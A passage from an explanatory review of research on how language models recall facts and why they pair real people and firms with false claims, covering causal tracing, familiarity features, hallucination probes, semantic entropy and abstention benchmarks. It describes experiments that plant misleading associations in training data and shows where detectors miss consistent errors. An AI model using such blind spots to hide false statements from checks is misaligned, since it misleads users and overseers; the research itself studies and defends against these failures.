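Meng and colleagues applied this to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The model has just finished reading the name at that position, which comes much earlier than the states just before the answer that were expected to matter. Restoring the output of a feed-forward block there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with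 1.6 for an attention block. Attention mattered more at the end of the sentence.

As a check, Meng and colleagues restored a state but held the feed-forward outputs at that token at their noisy values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests they matter because the middle feed-forward blocks later use them. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values made no comparable difference. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

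### The three steps of recall

Causal tracing shows which states matter but not how the model gets from a name to a particular fact about it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) investigated this in GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J. The researchers tested each model on about 1,200 unfinished sentences that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They describe three steps in this process.

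1. *Enrichment.* At the last token of the subject's name, the early feed-forward blocks add many associations with the subject.
2. *Passing on the relation.* Attention carries information about what the sentence asks for, such as an owner, to the final position.
3. *Extraction.* Attention at the final position uses this information to pick the matching association from the subject's hidden state.

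The researchers observed enrichment using the *logit lens*, which translates hidden states into words with the calculation that normally turns the last hidden state into scores for the next token. GPT-J's state for the American footballer Joe Montana gave "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling the output of ten early feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

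A different intervention suggests the order of the other two steps. It stops the final position from attending to certain words in a few neighbouring layers. Blocking the words outside the subject's name lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking the name lowered it by up to 60%. The name mattered in later layers than the other words did, so the model seems to first collect information about what is being asked and then collect the answer.

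In 68% of the GPT-2 sentences, the answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention block at the final position. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state at that point. Attention was therefore selecting the answer from many associations rather than copying the top-ranked one.

A model might process a question about an accounting scandal in the same way. As it reads "The auditor of Patisserie Valerie was", its early layers could associate the company with cakes, a fraud, a collapse and several accounting firms. Information that the question is about an auditor would reach the final position, and attention would then have to select Grant Thornton from those firms.

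### Corrections to the early picture

Attention blocks hold some factual associations, as well as the feed-forward blocks that the first studies pointed to. An attention block consists of several *heads* that work in parallel, each with its own weights. Geva and colleagues found that in 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% of those in GPT-J, the weights of some head linked the subject directly to the answer.

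Which components matter most also depends on the model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, applied causal tracing to 17 models. Early feed-forward blocks had the largest effects in the GPT and Llama models, as in the original study, but early attention blocks mattered more in Alibaba's Qwen models and in DeepSeek models based on Qwen.

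The evidence for this difference is mixed. When Choe and colleagues held the early attention outputs in the Qwen-based models at their noisy values, the recovery hardly shrank, although it should have if those outputs were essential. They attribute this to the test not fully suppressing attention, and report that a stricter test, which sets the outputs to zero, supports their conclusion. Alternatively, other parts of the network may make up for the missing attention. The main comparison used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 100 facts for each, so it gives reason for caution about Qwen but does not establish how it works.

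### Two places where recall fails

If recall depends on both enrichment and extraction, a failure in either could cause a wrong answer. Yu, Cao and colleagues looked for both failures in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024). They gave three models about 80,000 sentences to complete on simple facts, such as capital cities. Each sentence had a single correct answer.

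One study classified errors by applying the logit lens to the feed-forward outputs at the last token of the subject's name. If the right answer did not reach the top 1% of the vocabulary at any layer, the mistake was called an enrichment error, since the model seemed to have recalled too little. If it did reach the top 1%, the mistake was called an extraction error, since the model seemed to have recalled the answer but failed to choose it. For Llama-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the cut-off was 320th place.

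| | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Share of errors from enrichment | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Share of errors from extraction | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

An intervention supported the division between enrichment and extraction errors. The researchers added noise to the subject's name until the model preferred the right answer. This can work because noise may weaken a misleading association as well as a useful one. They then exchanged individual outputs between the noisy and original runs to see which affected the error most. These were mainly outputs of feed-forward blocks in the lower layers for enrichment errors, and of attention blocks in the upper layers, just before the answer, for extraction errors.

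The noise failed to make the model prefer the right answer in 86% of attempts on enrichment errors but only 45% of attempts on extraction errors. This makes sense if the model is already close to preferring the right answer when extraction fails. In extraction errors, the subject's name was also much more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. These errors probably overlap with *associated hallucinations*, wrong answers that depend strongly on what the model has learned about the subject.

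The percentages in the table are less reliable than the distinction between enrichment and extraction errors. The top 1% is a lenient threshold for counting an answer as recalled. A large country's name could rank 300th for almost any town, whether or not the model knows where that town is. In the paper's example of an extraction error, a model completes "Vladimir Nabokov was born in" with "Russia". This is true, since Nabokov was born in St Petersburg, and the researchers presumably counted it as wrong because their data expected a more specific answer. Yu and colleagues also write that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but their averages show slightly more uncertainty for extraction errors.

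A false pairing may arise because the model lacks the relevant knowledge or because it misuses knowledge it has. A model that knows little about a company may name a large accounting firm because large firms are good guesses. A model that has learned Deloitte's connection with the collapsed builder Probuild may still select the wrong role for the firm. Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformers made many errors of the second kind.

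### Why a familiar name gets an answer

Neither failure explains why a model gives an answer instead of "I don't know". Part of the reason seems to be that models represent whether a name is familiar.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this using *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few patterns from a collection of many thousands. Researchers call each pattern a *feature* and infer what it represents from the texts that activate it.

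The study mainly tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. It counted an entity as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if every answer was wrong. In the middle layers, some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. One "unknown" feature responded to the made-up player Wilson Brown, the film title "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

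These features affect whether the model answers a question. Gemma 2 2B normally declines to say when Wilson Brown was born, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened a "known" feature. When they strengthened an "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

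The features also affect recall. Some attention heads in the upper layers extract facts from the hidden state of a name, and these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made them attend less even to a famous name. Whether a model represents a name as familiar may therefore influence both whether it answers and how much it uses what it has stored about that name.

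Researchers traced a fuller version of this mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given plain text to continue, the model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with a guess, such as pickleball. When a user asks which sport Batkin plays, it says instead that it can't find a sports figure of that name. The tracing suggests that this caution is the default:

- Features for "can't answer" become active whenever a user puts a request to the assistant.
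- Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them.
- Features for known people and known answers suppress them, as when the user asks about Michael Jordan.

When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess.

### The Karpathy example

The same work includes a naturally occurring false pairing. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but other researchers in Karpathy's field wrote it, so the error is a peer swap.

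Karpathy's name activated several of the "known" features that Jordan's name activates, though more weakly. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model supplied a title. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the model refused to answer. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, his name did not activate those features, and the model said it could not confidently name one.

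The error therefore began with a check that was too coarse. Recognising Karpathy is good evidence that the model can say what he works on, but weak evidence that it can name one of his papers. The same check would do little to stop a false statement about Deloitte, since any model trained on business news will recognise the name. This may partly explain why Bard gave detailed but false accounts of scandals involving large accounting firms, although nobody has traced how it produced those answers.

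The mechanism explains why the model answered, but not why it gave that title. Once the model starts to answer, a famous paper on deep learning is a plausible guess for someone known for deep learning. The earlier research on frequent associations is more relevant to which title it gives.

The features also explain only part of the behaviour. The researchers had to change them by large amounts to get clear effects, and activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Familiarity also cannot explain every confident answer about a person. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had no public profile, so his name should not have suppressed a default refusal, yet ChatGPT falsely described him as a murderer. That was a different model, though, and it may have had a weaker default refusal or none.

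### When the answer is in the passage

All these experiments concern facts stored in the weights. If a retrieved article says that firm A was a company's auditor and firm B its administrator, the model can take these facts from the text instead of recalling them, but it has to keep each firm linked to its role, a task researchers call *binding*.

A model has to identify which entity a name refers to before it can bind the name to a role. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hidden states distinguish entities that share a name, using GPT-2, three Llama models and Mistral 7B. It measured how well the hidden states from many mentions of each entity formed separate groups. In Llama-2 7B, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed before the first layer and clearly separated by layer 8. Over the same layers,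 the model's overall grouping score for ambiguous names, which runs from 0 to 1 and is not an AUROC, rose from 0.38 to 0.87. The best layers of the five models scored between 0.8 and 0.9.

The models were worse at recognising one entity under several names, scoring 0.66 to 0.8. In Llama-2, that score fell again after layer 8. The researchers suggest that predicting the next word in the later layers may interfere with keeping entities apart. If so, a model could distinguish two people in its early layers and partly lose that distinction before it writes about them.

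The experiment favoured the models in two ways. The researchers gave each model every sentence twice and used the hidden state at the second mention of the name, after all the clues had appeared. In ordinary reading, a name in a headline comes before the details that show whose it is, and the hidden state at that name cannot take later words into account. The researchers also compressed the hidden states using the directions that best separated entities they had already labelled. The scores show that the hidden states contain information about whose name it is, but not that the model uses this information when it writes a biography.

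### Errors despite sufficient facts

In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model has all the facts it needs. They gave 5,000 questions about films to Llama-2 7B. Each question came with a list of up to 20 short facts, such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001", and the list always included the answer. They took two measurements for each response.

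- *Concentration* is the share of attention on the facts that connect the question directly to the answer, minus the share on the other facts.
- *Grounding* is the similarity between the model's hidden states as it writes the answer and the closest of the relevant supplied facts.

They then split the responses into four groups at the median of each measure. They repeated the analysis on questions that required combining two facts and on questions about tables. The table shows the share of wrong answers in each group.

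| Concentration | Grounding | One fact | Two facts combined | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that weak grounding is the more consistent sign of error, and that the effect of concentrated attention depends on the task. The model did best on each task when concentration was low and grounding was high. But when it had to combine two facts, concentration mattered more than grounding, and answers with high grounding and high concentration were wrong twice as often as those with low grounding and low concentration. With tables, the model was wrong so often that error rates differed little by either measure.

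Li and colleagues' explanation of the cause is more speculative. They attribute weak grounding to the feed-forward blocks and say the model falls back on facts stored in its weights. However, the grounding score uses the hidden state near the end of the network, which attention also contributes to. A low score shows the state is unlike the supplied facts, but it doesn't show that a stored fact has replaced them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. For the film questions that needed one fact, the correlations with error were also weak, at 0.05 for concentration and 0.15 for grounding (ignoring the sign).

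Stronger models make far fewer mistakes of this kind when the facts they are given are short and clear. In Hu and colleagues' test on similar scientists, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors once they had both profiles. The web pages that an AI search tool draws on are longer and less orderly than a pair of profiles, and they may not contain the answer.

### Is there a point of no return?

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, make a stronger claim about where errors arise. They argue that an error becomes inevitable at a particular *commitment layer*. Their method combines several tracing techniques to draw a map of associations at each layer. It then calculates how much of their total strength supports the correct interpretation:

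score = strength of correct associations ÷ strength of all active associations

In one example, Qwen 3 has to interpret a word in a passage about a river. An association with money appears at layer 15, later becomes stronger than the correct one, and by layer 28 has led to the wrong answer. In another example, about a person called Elon Ganor, the words "Elon" and "tech" activate a strong association with Elon Musk, and the model names Musk instead. This resembles a namesake merger, although the two men share only a first name.

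Bhatia and colleagues report a correlation of −0.863 between models' average scores and their rates of hallucination. This is consistent with the keyword experiments and supports the idea that errors occur when correct associations are weak relative to misleading ones. The correlation is not evidence that errors become irreversible after the commitment layer, which the researchers identify as the layer where the correct score has collapsed and the wrong association has stabilised. To test for irreversibility, they would have to intervene in later layers and see whether the answer stays the same.

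The decoding method CoDA acts only after the last layer has finished, yet it recovered many correct answers, which suggests that some errors are still reversible at that point. A commitment layer could usefully describe one error, but the layer depends on the question, so it does not identify a single faulty part of the model that a developer could replace.

The proposed conflict between a fast "associative" pathway and a slower "contextual" one is also tentative. Bhatia and colleagues say they have not causally isolated the two pathways, and they do not claim that one is in the feed-forward blocks and the other in attention.

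### Finding a fact and changing it

Causal tracing seems to offer a way to correct a false association, by finding where the model stores it and changing the weights there. Meng and colleagues used this kind of edit to test their conclusion about where models store facts. They changed the weights of one feed-forward block in the middle layers to insert new facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris, and took their success as support for that conclusion.

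Geva and colleagues summarise *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal, Been Kim and Asma Ghandeharioun, 2023) as showing that editing weights outside the places where tracing locates a fact can also change that fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored at the edited location.

Each layer adds to the same hidden state, so an edit to one layer can outweigh what another contributes. Suppose layer 15 contributes a strong signal for "Seattle". A developer could change layer 15 to contribute "Paris" instead, or leave it alone and make layer 20 contribute enough "Paris" to outweigh it. Both edits would change the answer, but only the first would change the layer that the original association came from.

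Causal tracing still has some use despite this objection. It shows which hidden states carry information while the model processes a sentence, and Yu and colleagues' interventions show which outputs contribute to an error. But neither method identifies which weights to change. To stop a model from falsely accusing Brian Hood of bribery, a developer would still have to try different edits and check each one for side effects.

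### From simple facts to accusations

Most of these experiments used facts much simpler than an accusation. The studies of recall and its two points of failure used facts such as birthplaces, capital cities and the owners of companies. The tests of familiar names in Gemma and Llama covered players, films, cities and songs, and the study of supplied facts used films and tables. The Karpathy example is the closest to a false pairing, since it links a person to a piece of work, but it is one case in one model. None of these studies traced a role swap in which a model named a witness, reporter or whistleblower as the culprit.

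The difference matters for at least two reasons. First, tracing relies on a clear subject such as "The Space Needle", whose last token carries much of the information. A scandal often has no name, only a description spread over several sentences, so it is unclear where enrichment would take place. Second, Yu and colleagues used only queries with one correct answer, whereas a bribery case has several people in several roles, all strongly associated with it.

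A researcher could apply the method to a role swap like the one in Hood's case. They could give an open model that makes the same mistake a sentence about the banknote scandal that ends "Hood was the", and add noise to his name. If "culprit" remained just as likely, the model would be drawing the answer from the description of the scandal, regardless of who the sentence was about. If it became much less likely, the model would be relying on something it associates with Hood himself, and restoring hidden states one at a time could show where that association enters.

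## Whether internal signals can reveal a false pairing

Unlike tracing experiments, which start from an answer researchers already know to be wrong, a detector has to judge an answer without knowing whether it is correct. It does this by examining the model's hidden states or comparing several of its answers. Published detectors often reach AUROCs of about 0.9, but these figures average over many kinds of error. The errors most similar to false pairings about well-known people and firms are among the hardest to detect.

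### Associated and unassociated errors

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about a subject, regardless of whether the answer is true. In one example, a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. This answer is false but draws on a real association, since Obama made his career in Chicago and training text often mentions them together. Cheang and colleagues call this an *associated hallucination*. They call it an *unassociated hallucination* when a model has no information about a woman named Brenda Johnston and guesses that she was born in Portland.

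To tell the two apart, they gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished sentences, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Whenever a model answered wrongly, they ran the sentence again but blocked attention to the person's name, so later positions could not take information from it. If the model's output probabilities changed a lot, the answer had depended on the name.

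They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the original probabilities P and the new ones Q with their average, M:

divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no overlap. Suppose a model gives one name 80% and another 20%. If blocking the subject's name changes the probabilities to 30% and 70%, the divergence is about 0.19. If it changes them only to 70% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.01.

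The cut-off was the average divergence for correct answers. Wrong answers above it counted as associated and the rest as unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Mistral gave 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655. About one error in six or seven was associated. The cut-off is strict, because many correct answers must also fall below it. Some errors labelled "unassociated" may therefore depend on the subject about as much as an ordinary correct answer does.

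### Why associated errors resemble correct answers

The researchers then altered hidden states at different layers of the network, both at the subject's name and at the end of the sentence. The same parts of the network mattered for correct answers and associated errors, and they matched the recall pathway that Geva and colleagues had described. The changes had much weaker effects on unassociated errors.

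The hidden states at the end of the sentence show why a probe might detect unassociated errors but miss associated ones. In Llama's early layers, these states were very similar across questions, with an average similarity of about 0.9 (1 means they point in the same direction). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and for associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. Information about a particular person seems to push each hidden state in its own direction. Without much of that information, the states stay in a cluster that a probe can learn to recognise. Associated errors form no such cluster and overlap with the correct answers.

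Associated errors are also more common for famous subjects. The researchers sorted people by views of their Wikipedia pages. For the least-viewed group, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors, 5% were correct and 1% were associated errors. For the most-viewed group, the figures were 34%, 52% and 14%. Llama thus made fewer errors about the most-viewed people, but nearly three in ten of those errors were associated, compared with about one in a hundred for the least-viewed.

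### How well detectors and refusal training worked

Cheang and colleagues tested three kinds of probe and two simpler signals, the probability of the answer and the popularity of the subject. Across the two models, AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 for unassociated errors and from 0.46 to 0.69 for associated errors. The best probe read Llama's final hidden state and scored 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated ones. The probability of the answer scored 0.86 for unassociated errors but 0.49 for associated ones, no better than guessing.

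A working detector would perform much worse on associated errors than on unassociated ones. With the cut-off at 0.5, a probe on Llama's final hidden state caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated errors, the figures were 60% and 32%.

The researchers also tried *refusal training*, in which a model learns to decline questions it would get wrong. They trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. It then declined 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. This was no higher than the 29.5% it declined among questions it had originally answered correctly. When the researchers trained it on associated errors instead, the refusal rate for questions that had produced such errors rose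 to only 33%.

These experiments used two small models without chat training and, like most of the tracing studies, only simple questions about single facts. The researchers classed errors as associated when they depended strongly on attention to the subject, so some of the similarity between these errors and correct answers comes from the labelling itself. The changes to hidden states are not a fully independent check, though the researchers treat them as independent, because a hidden state at the subject's name can influence the end of the sentence only through attention.

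The detection results are less open to this objection. A probe that detected truth directly would have flagged false answers even when they depended strongly on the subject's name. The probe tested did poorly on associated errors, which suggests that it mostly detected something else.

### Planting a misleading association

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created the misleading associations themselves. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. They then linked surnames to particular values of these attributes. A setting, ρ (rho), controlled how strong the link was. At ρ = 0.9, nine people in ten had the value linked to their surname, and the tenth had one chosen at random.

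The researchers trained small models on half of these people and kept the others for testing. They tried five detectors, including a probe and several measures of the model's uncertainty. All five became less accurate as ρ rose, and most performed poorly when ρ was 0.9. The same happened when they trained SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, on similar data.

Stronger surname associations also made refusal training less effective. The researchers taught models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, then tested them on 5,000 people they had learned about and 5,000 they had not. When the associations were stronger, the models gave fewer correct answers about the first group and fewer refusals about the second. Models with a billion parameters were no more resistant to this effect than those with 100 million.

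These results agree with those of Cheang and colleagues. In the second group, however, a strong association with the surname hid errors that should have been easy to spot because the people were unfamiliar to the model. Errors about an obscure person may therefore be as hard to detect as errors about a famous one if the person's name strongly suggests a nationality, a profession or a celebrity.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in existing models, using SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. They estimated how strongly the names in a question and its answer are associated by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention at least one. If 20 articles mention both and 80 mention at least one, the value is 0.25. In GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two open models, answers with higher values came with more stated confidence and varied less between repeated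 attempts. In the two open models, where the researchers could also test probes, most detectors were barely better than guessing on answers with the highest values. This evidence is only correlational, but it covers much larger models than the controlled experiments do.

They also give a mathematical argument for a simplified kind of learner. In some regions of its data, the input predicts the right label 99% of the time, and in others the label is random. They prove that, under certain conditions, a learner that generalises well becomes confident throughout the predictable regions, even about cases it has never seen, so no confidence cut-off can separate what it remembers from what it infers. A learner that only memorised its examples would be easy to check but could not handle new cases. However, they count every confident answer about an unseen case as a hallucination, even though 99%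 of those answers would be right. Their argument therefore explains why confidence does not reveal whether a model has learned a particular fact, which is different from whether its answer is true.

### Why asking again can fail

A user without access to hidden states can ask a question several times and see whether the answers agree. The best-known version of this idea is *semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, describe how it works. The software samples several answers, often ten, and groups those that mean the same thing, so "Deloitte" and "It was Deloitte" count as one answer. If p is the share of answers in each group, then

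semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Suppose a user asks a model ten times who audited the cake chain Patisserie Valerie. If the model names Grant Thornton four times, Deloitte three times and KPMG three times, the entropy of its answers is about 1.09, a clear warning. If it gives the same name all ten times, the entropy is zero, whether that name is Deloitte, which is wrong, or Grant Thornton, which is right.

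Repeating the question shows how the model spreads its probability over possible answers, but not which answer is true. A model that gives a wrong name 60% of the time will almost never give it ten times in a row. One that gives it 97% of the time will do so in about three out of four sets of ten attempts.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They called an error *self-consistent* if the model's most probable answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. The table shows the range of AUROCs for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two question sets.

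| Detector | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained and tested on the same kind of question | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, tested on a different kind of question | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probes on two models, same kind of question | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

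Semantic entropy fails largely because of how it is defined, since an error that never varies has an entropy of zero. The drop in probes' performance is more informative because probes do not compare repeated answers. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) argues that methods based on hidden states also "fail fundamentally" on such errors, but Tan and colleagues' figures show a decline rather than a complete failure.

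The last row comes from a method that gives the answer to a second model and combines probes on both models' hidden states. The second model helps because different models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. The overlap might be greater for a famous scandal, if both models had learned a misleading association from the same news coverage.

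Increasing model size does not seem to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became much rarer as models got larger, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

The share of errors that count as repeated depends heavily on the definition. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's errors on a reading comprehension test were identical in all ten attempts. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) sampled three answers and counted an error as repeated if at least two agreed. By this looser standard, 59% to 77% of the errors made by Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge questions were repeated.

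Darshan and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.34 to 0.55 for repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 for varying ones. They point out that this comparison is circular, because agreement between answers both defines the groups and serves as the detector. So they kept the groups fixed and measured differences in the wording and meaning of the full responses instead. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. (Their full set of models included two that generate text by gradually filling in blanks, and for these a detector that used only a single answer also tended to do worse on repeated errors.)

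Cheang and colleagues compared five sampled answers from Llama to detect errors. The AUROC was 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones, so associated errors tend to recur across samples, but not always.

Rewording a question may expose errors that repeating it misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates wrong answers that become correct under an equivalent wording from those that recur under every wording. A false pairing that depends on one misleading keyword might belong to the first group. The paper calls the second group "confabulations", which is confusing because researchers who use semantic entropy usually use that word for arbitrary errors that vary between attempts.

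### Better results on longer answers

Obeso and colleagues report more encouraging results with probes trained to check each name, date, citation or similar detail as a model writes it. To get training labels, they had Claude take thousands of long answers, search the web for the details in them, and mark each detail it could not support. A simple probe on Llama 3.3 70B reached an AUROC of 0.87, and training a small adapter alongside the probe raised this to 0.90. Semantic entropy, adapted to long answers by sampling ten continuations from just before each detail, reached 0.71.

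When the cut-off was set to flag 10% of supported details, the better probe caught 72% of unsupported ones. The labels limit the precision of this measurement. In a test with errors the researchers inserted, Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly marked 16% of unchanged details.

These results are consistent with the poor scores for associated errors, because an overall AUROC depends on the mix of error types. In Cheang and colleagues' Llama sample, 16% of the errors were associated. A detector that scored 0.69 on those and 0.93 on the others would have an overall AUROC of 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89. A model may invent many references in a long answer, and detecting those could raise the overall score even if the detector missed a few false statements about real people.

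Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that when a statement wrongly connects two real things, "there is no single hallucinated entity to detect". Their labels still cover some of these cases, because they instructed Claude to check whether a name was correct in its sentence as well as whether it existed. Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase, such as a claim that someone joined the National Academy of Sciences in 1946, but such phrases were a minority and the paper gives no separate AUROC for them. The probes may detect some false pairings, but their overall score does not show how many.

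Asking models to check their own answers worked less well. When Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether particular sentences in their long answers contained a hallucination, the AUROCs were only 0.58 to 0.68.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Some of the highest scores come from an easier task, detecting whether a model has encountered a name before. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Probes separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. But the smallest model could recognise a name without being able to describe the person accurately. When asked five times for a one-sentence description of each of 42 famous athletes, it did not get all five fully correct for any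 of them, while the largest model did for 19.

Separating right from wrong answers about the famous athletes was much harder. One probe reached 0.93, but results varied so much between models and grading standards that Brzezinka calls this figure suggestive. Semantic entropy reached up to 0.87, better than other signals that had worked well for recognising names. The smaller models mostly went wrong by adding invented achievements to a correct description, and repeated sampling would catch these errors if the models invented a different title each time. This may explain why semantic entropy did well here despite its weakness on associated errors. Errors about a familiar name are therefore not always consistent.

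This fits Tong and colleagues' argument that no single detector suits every error. They distinguish four causes of error: missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, distraction by the question and unstable reasoning. Repeated sampling suits unstable reasoning, and outside evidence is most useful when the model's own knowledge is unreliable. Their keyword-removal detector targets distraction.

### Which false pairings a probe should detect

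None of these studies scored false pairings separately, so their results support only predictions about them. A probe should work best when the model has learned little about the actor and nothing else in the question strongly suggests an answer. If a user asks which scandal a small regional accounting firm was involved in, the model may name one almost at random. That peer swap should look like an unassociated error, and asking again would probably produce a different answer.

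A peer swap involving a familiar name such as Deloitte is less predictable. If the model does not strongly associate the firm with a particular scandal, its answers may vary enough for repeated sampling to help detect the error. If its training text often mentions Deloitte alongside another firm's scandal, it may give the same wrong answer every time, with hidden states much like those for a correct answer.

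Role swaps should be among the hardest errors to detect. A model that calls Brian Hood a culprit is probably drawing on a real association between him and the bribery scandal, so a probe for whether the model is recalling something about him would give a positive result. To catch the error, a probe would have to detect whether the model had linked him to the right role, and the experiments on parents, spouses and birth dates give little reason to expect that it could.

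When a model merges two people who share a name, the error sometimes cannot be detected from its hidden states. Suppose a dentist and a mayor have the same name, and a user asks who the man is, giving only that name. The model answers with a bribery conviction, which is true of the mayor but false of the dentist. The model receives the same tokens whichever man the user means, so its hidden states are identical when it gives the same answer, and any probe must assign the same score in both cases. Only further information, such as a profession or a town, could separate the two men.

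Nearly all this evidence concerns facts stored in the model's weights, so it does not directly cover errors from misread web pages. Obeso and colleagues did not design their probes to find contradictions with a supplied source. A model that takes a reporter's name from a byline and presents him as the defendant may show internal signs of confusion that another probe could be trained to detect. A probe for misreading would not help if the mistake is in the page itself, because the model can repeat it without misreading anything.

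## Attempts at prevention

A model can avoid naming the wrong auditor for a company by saying it doesn't know who the auditor was. Researchers call this *abstention*. It needs no probe or web search, but it works only if the model declines to answer when its knowledge is poor.

### Declining to answer

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures abstention with hard factual questions about business, law, health and other fields. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain the procedure. The model has no access to the web or any other tool. Its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A second model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The *hallucination rate* covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

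hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 25%, because the 10 wrong answers are divided by the 40 questions it didn't get right. Only about 14% of the answers it gave were wrong, so the rate can look alarming for a model that answers many questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The first two columns below come mostly from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Claude's percentage of right answers and all of the last column are calculated from the published scores.

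| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |

For every 100 questions, Claude gave about 17 more right answers than Argon and about 15 more wrong ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also had a 50% rate in October. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%.

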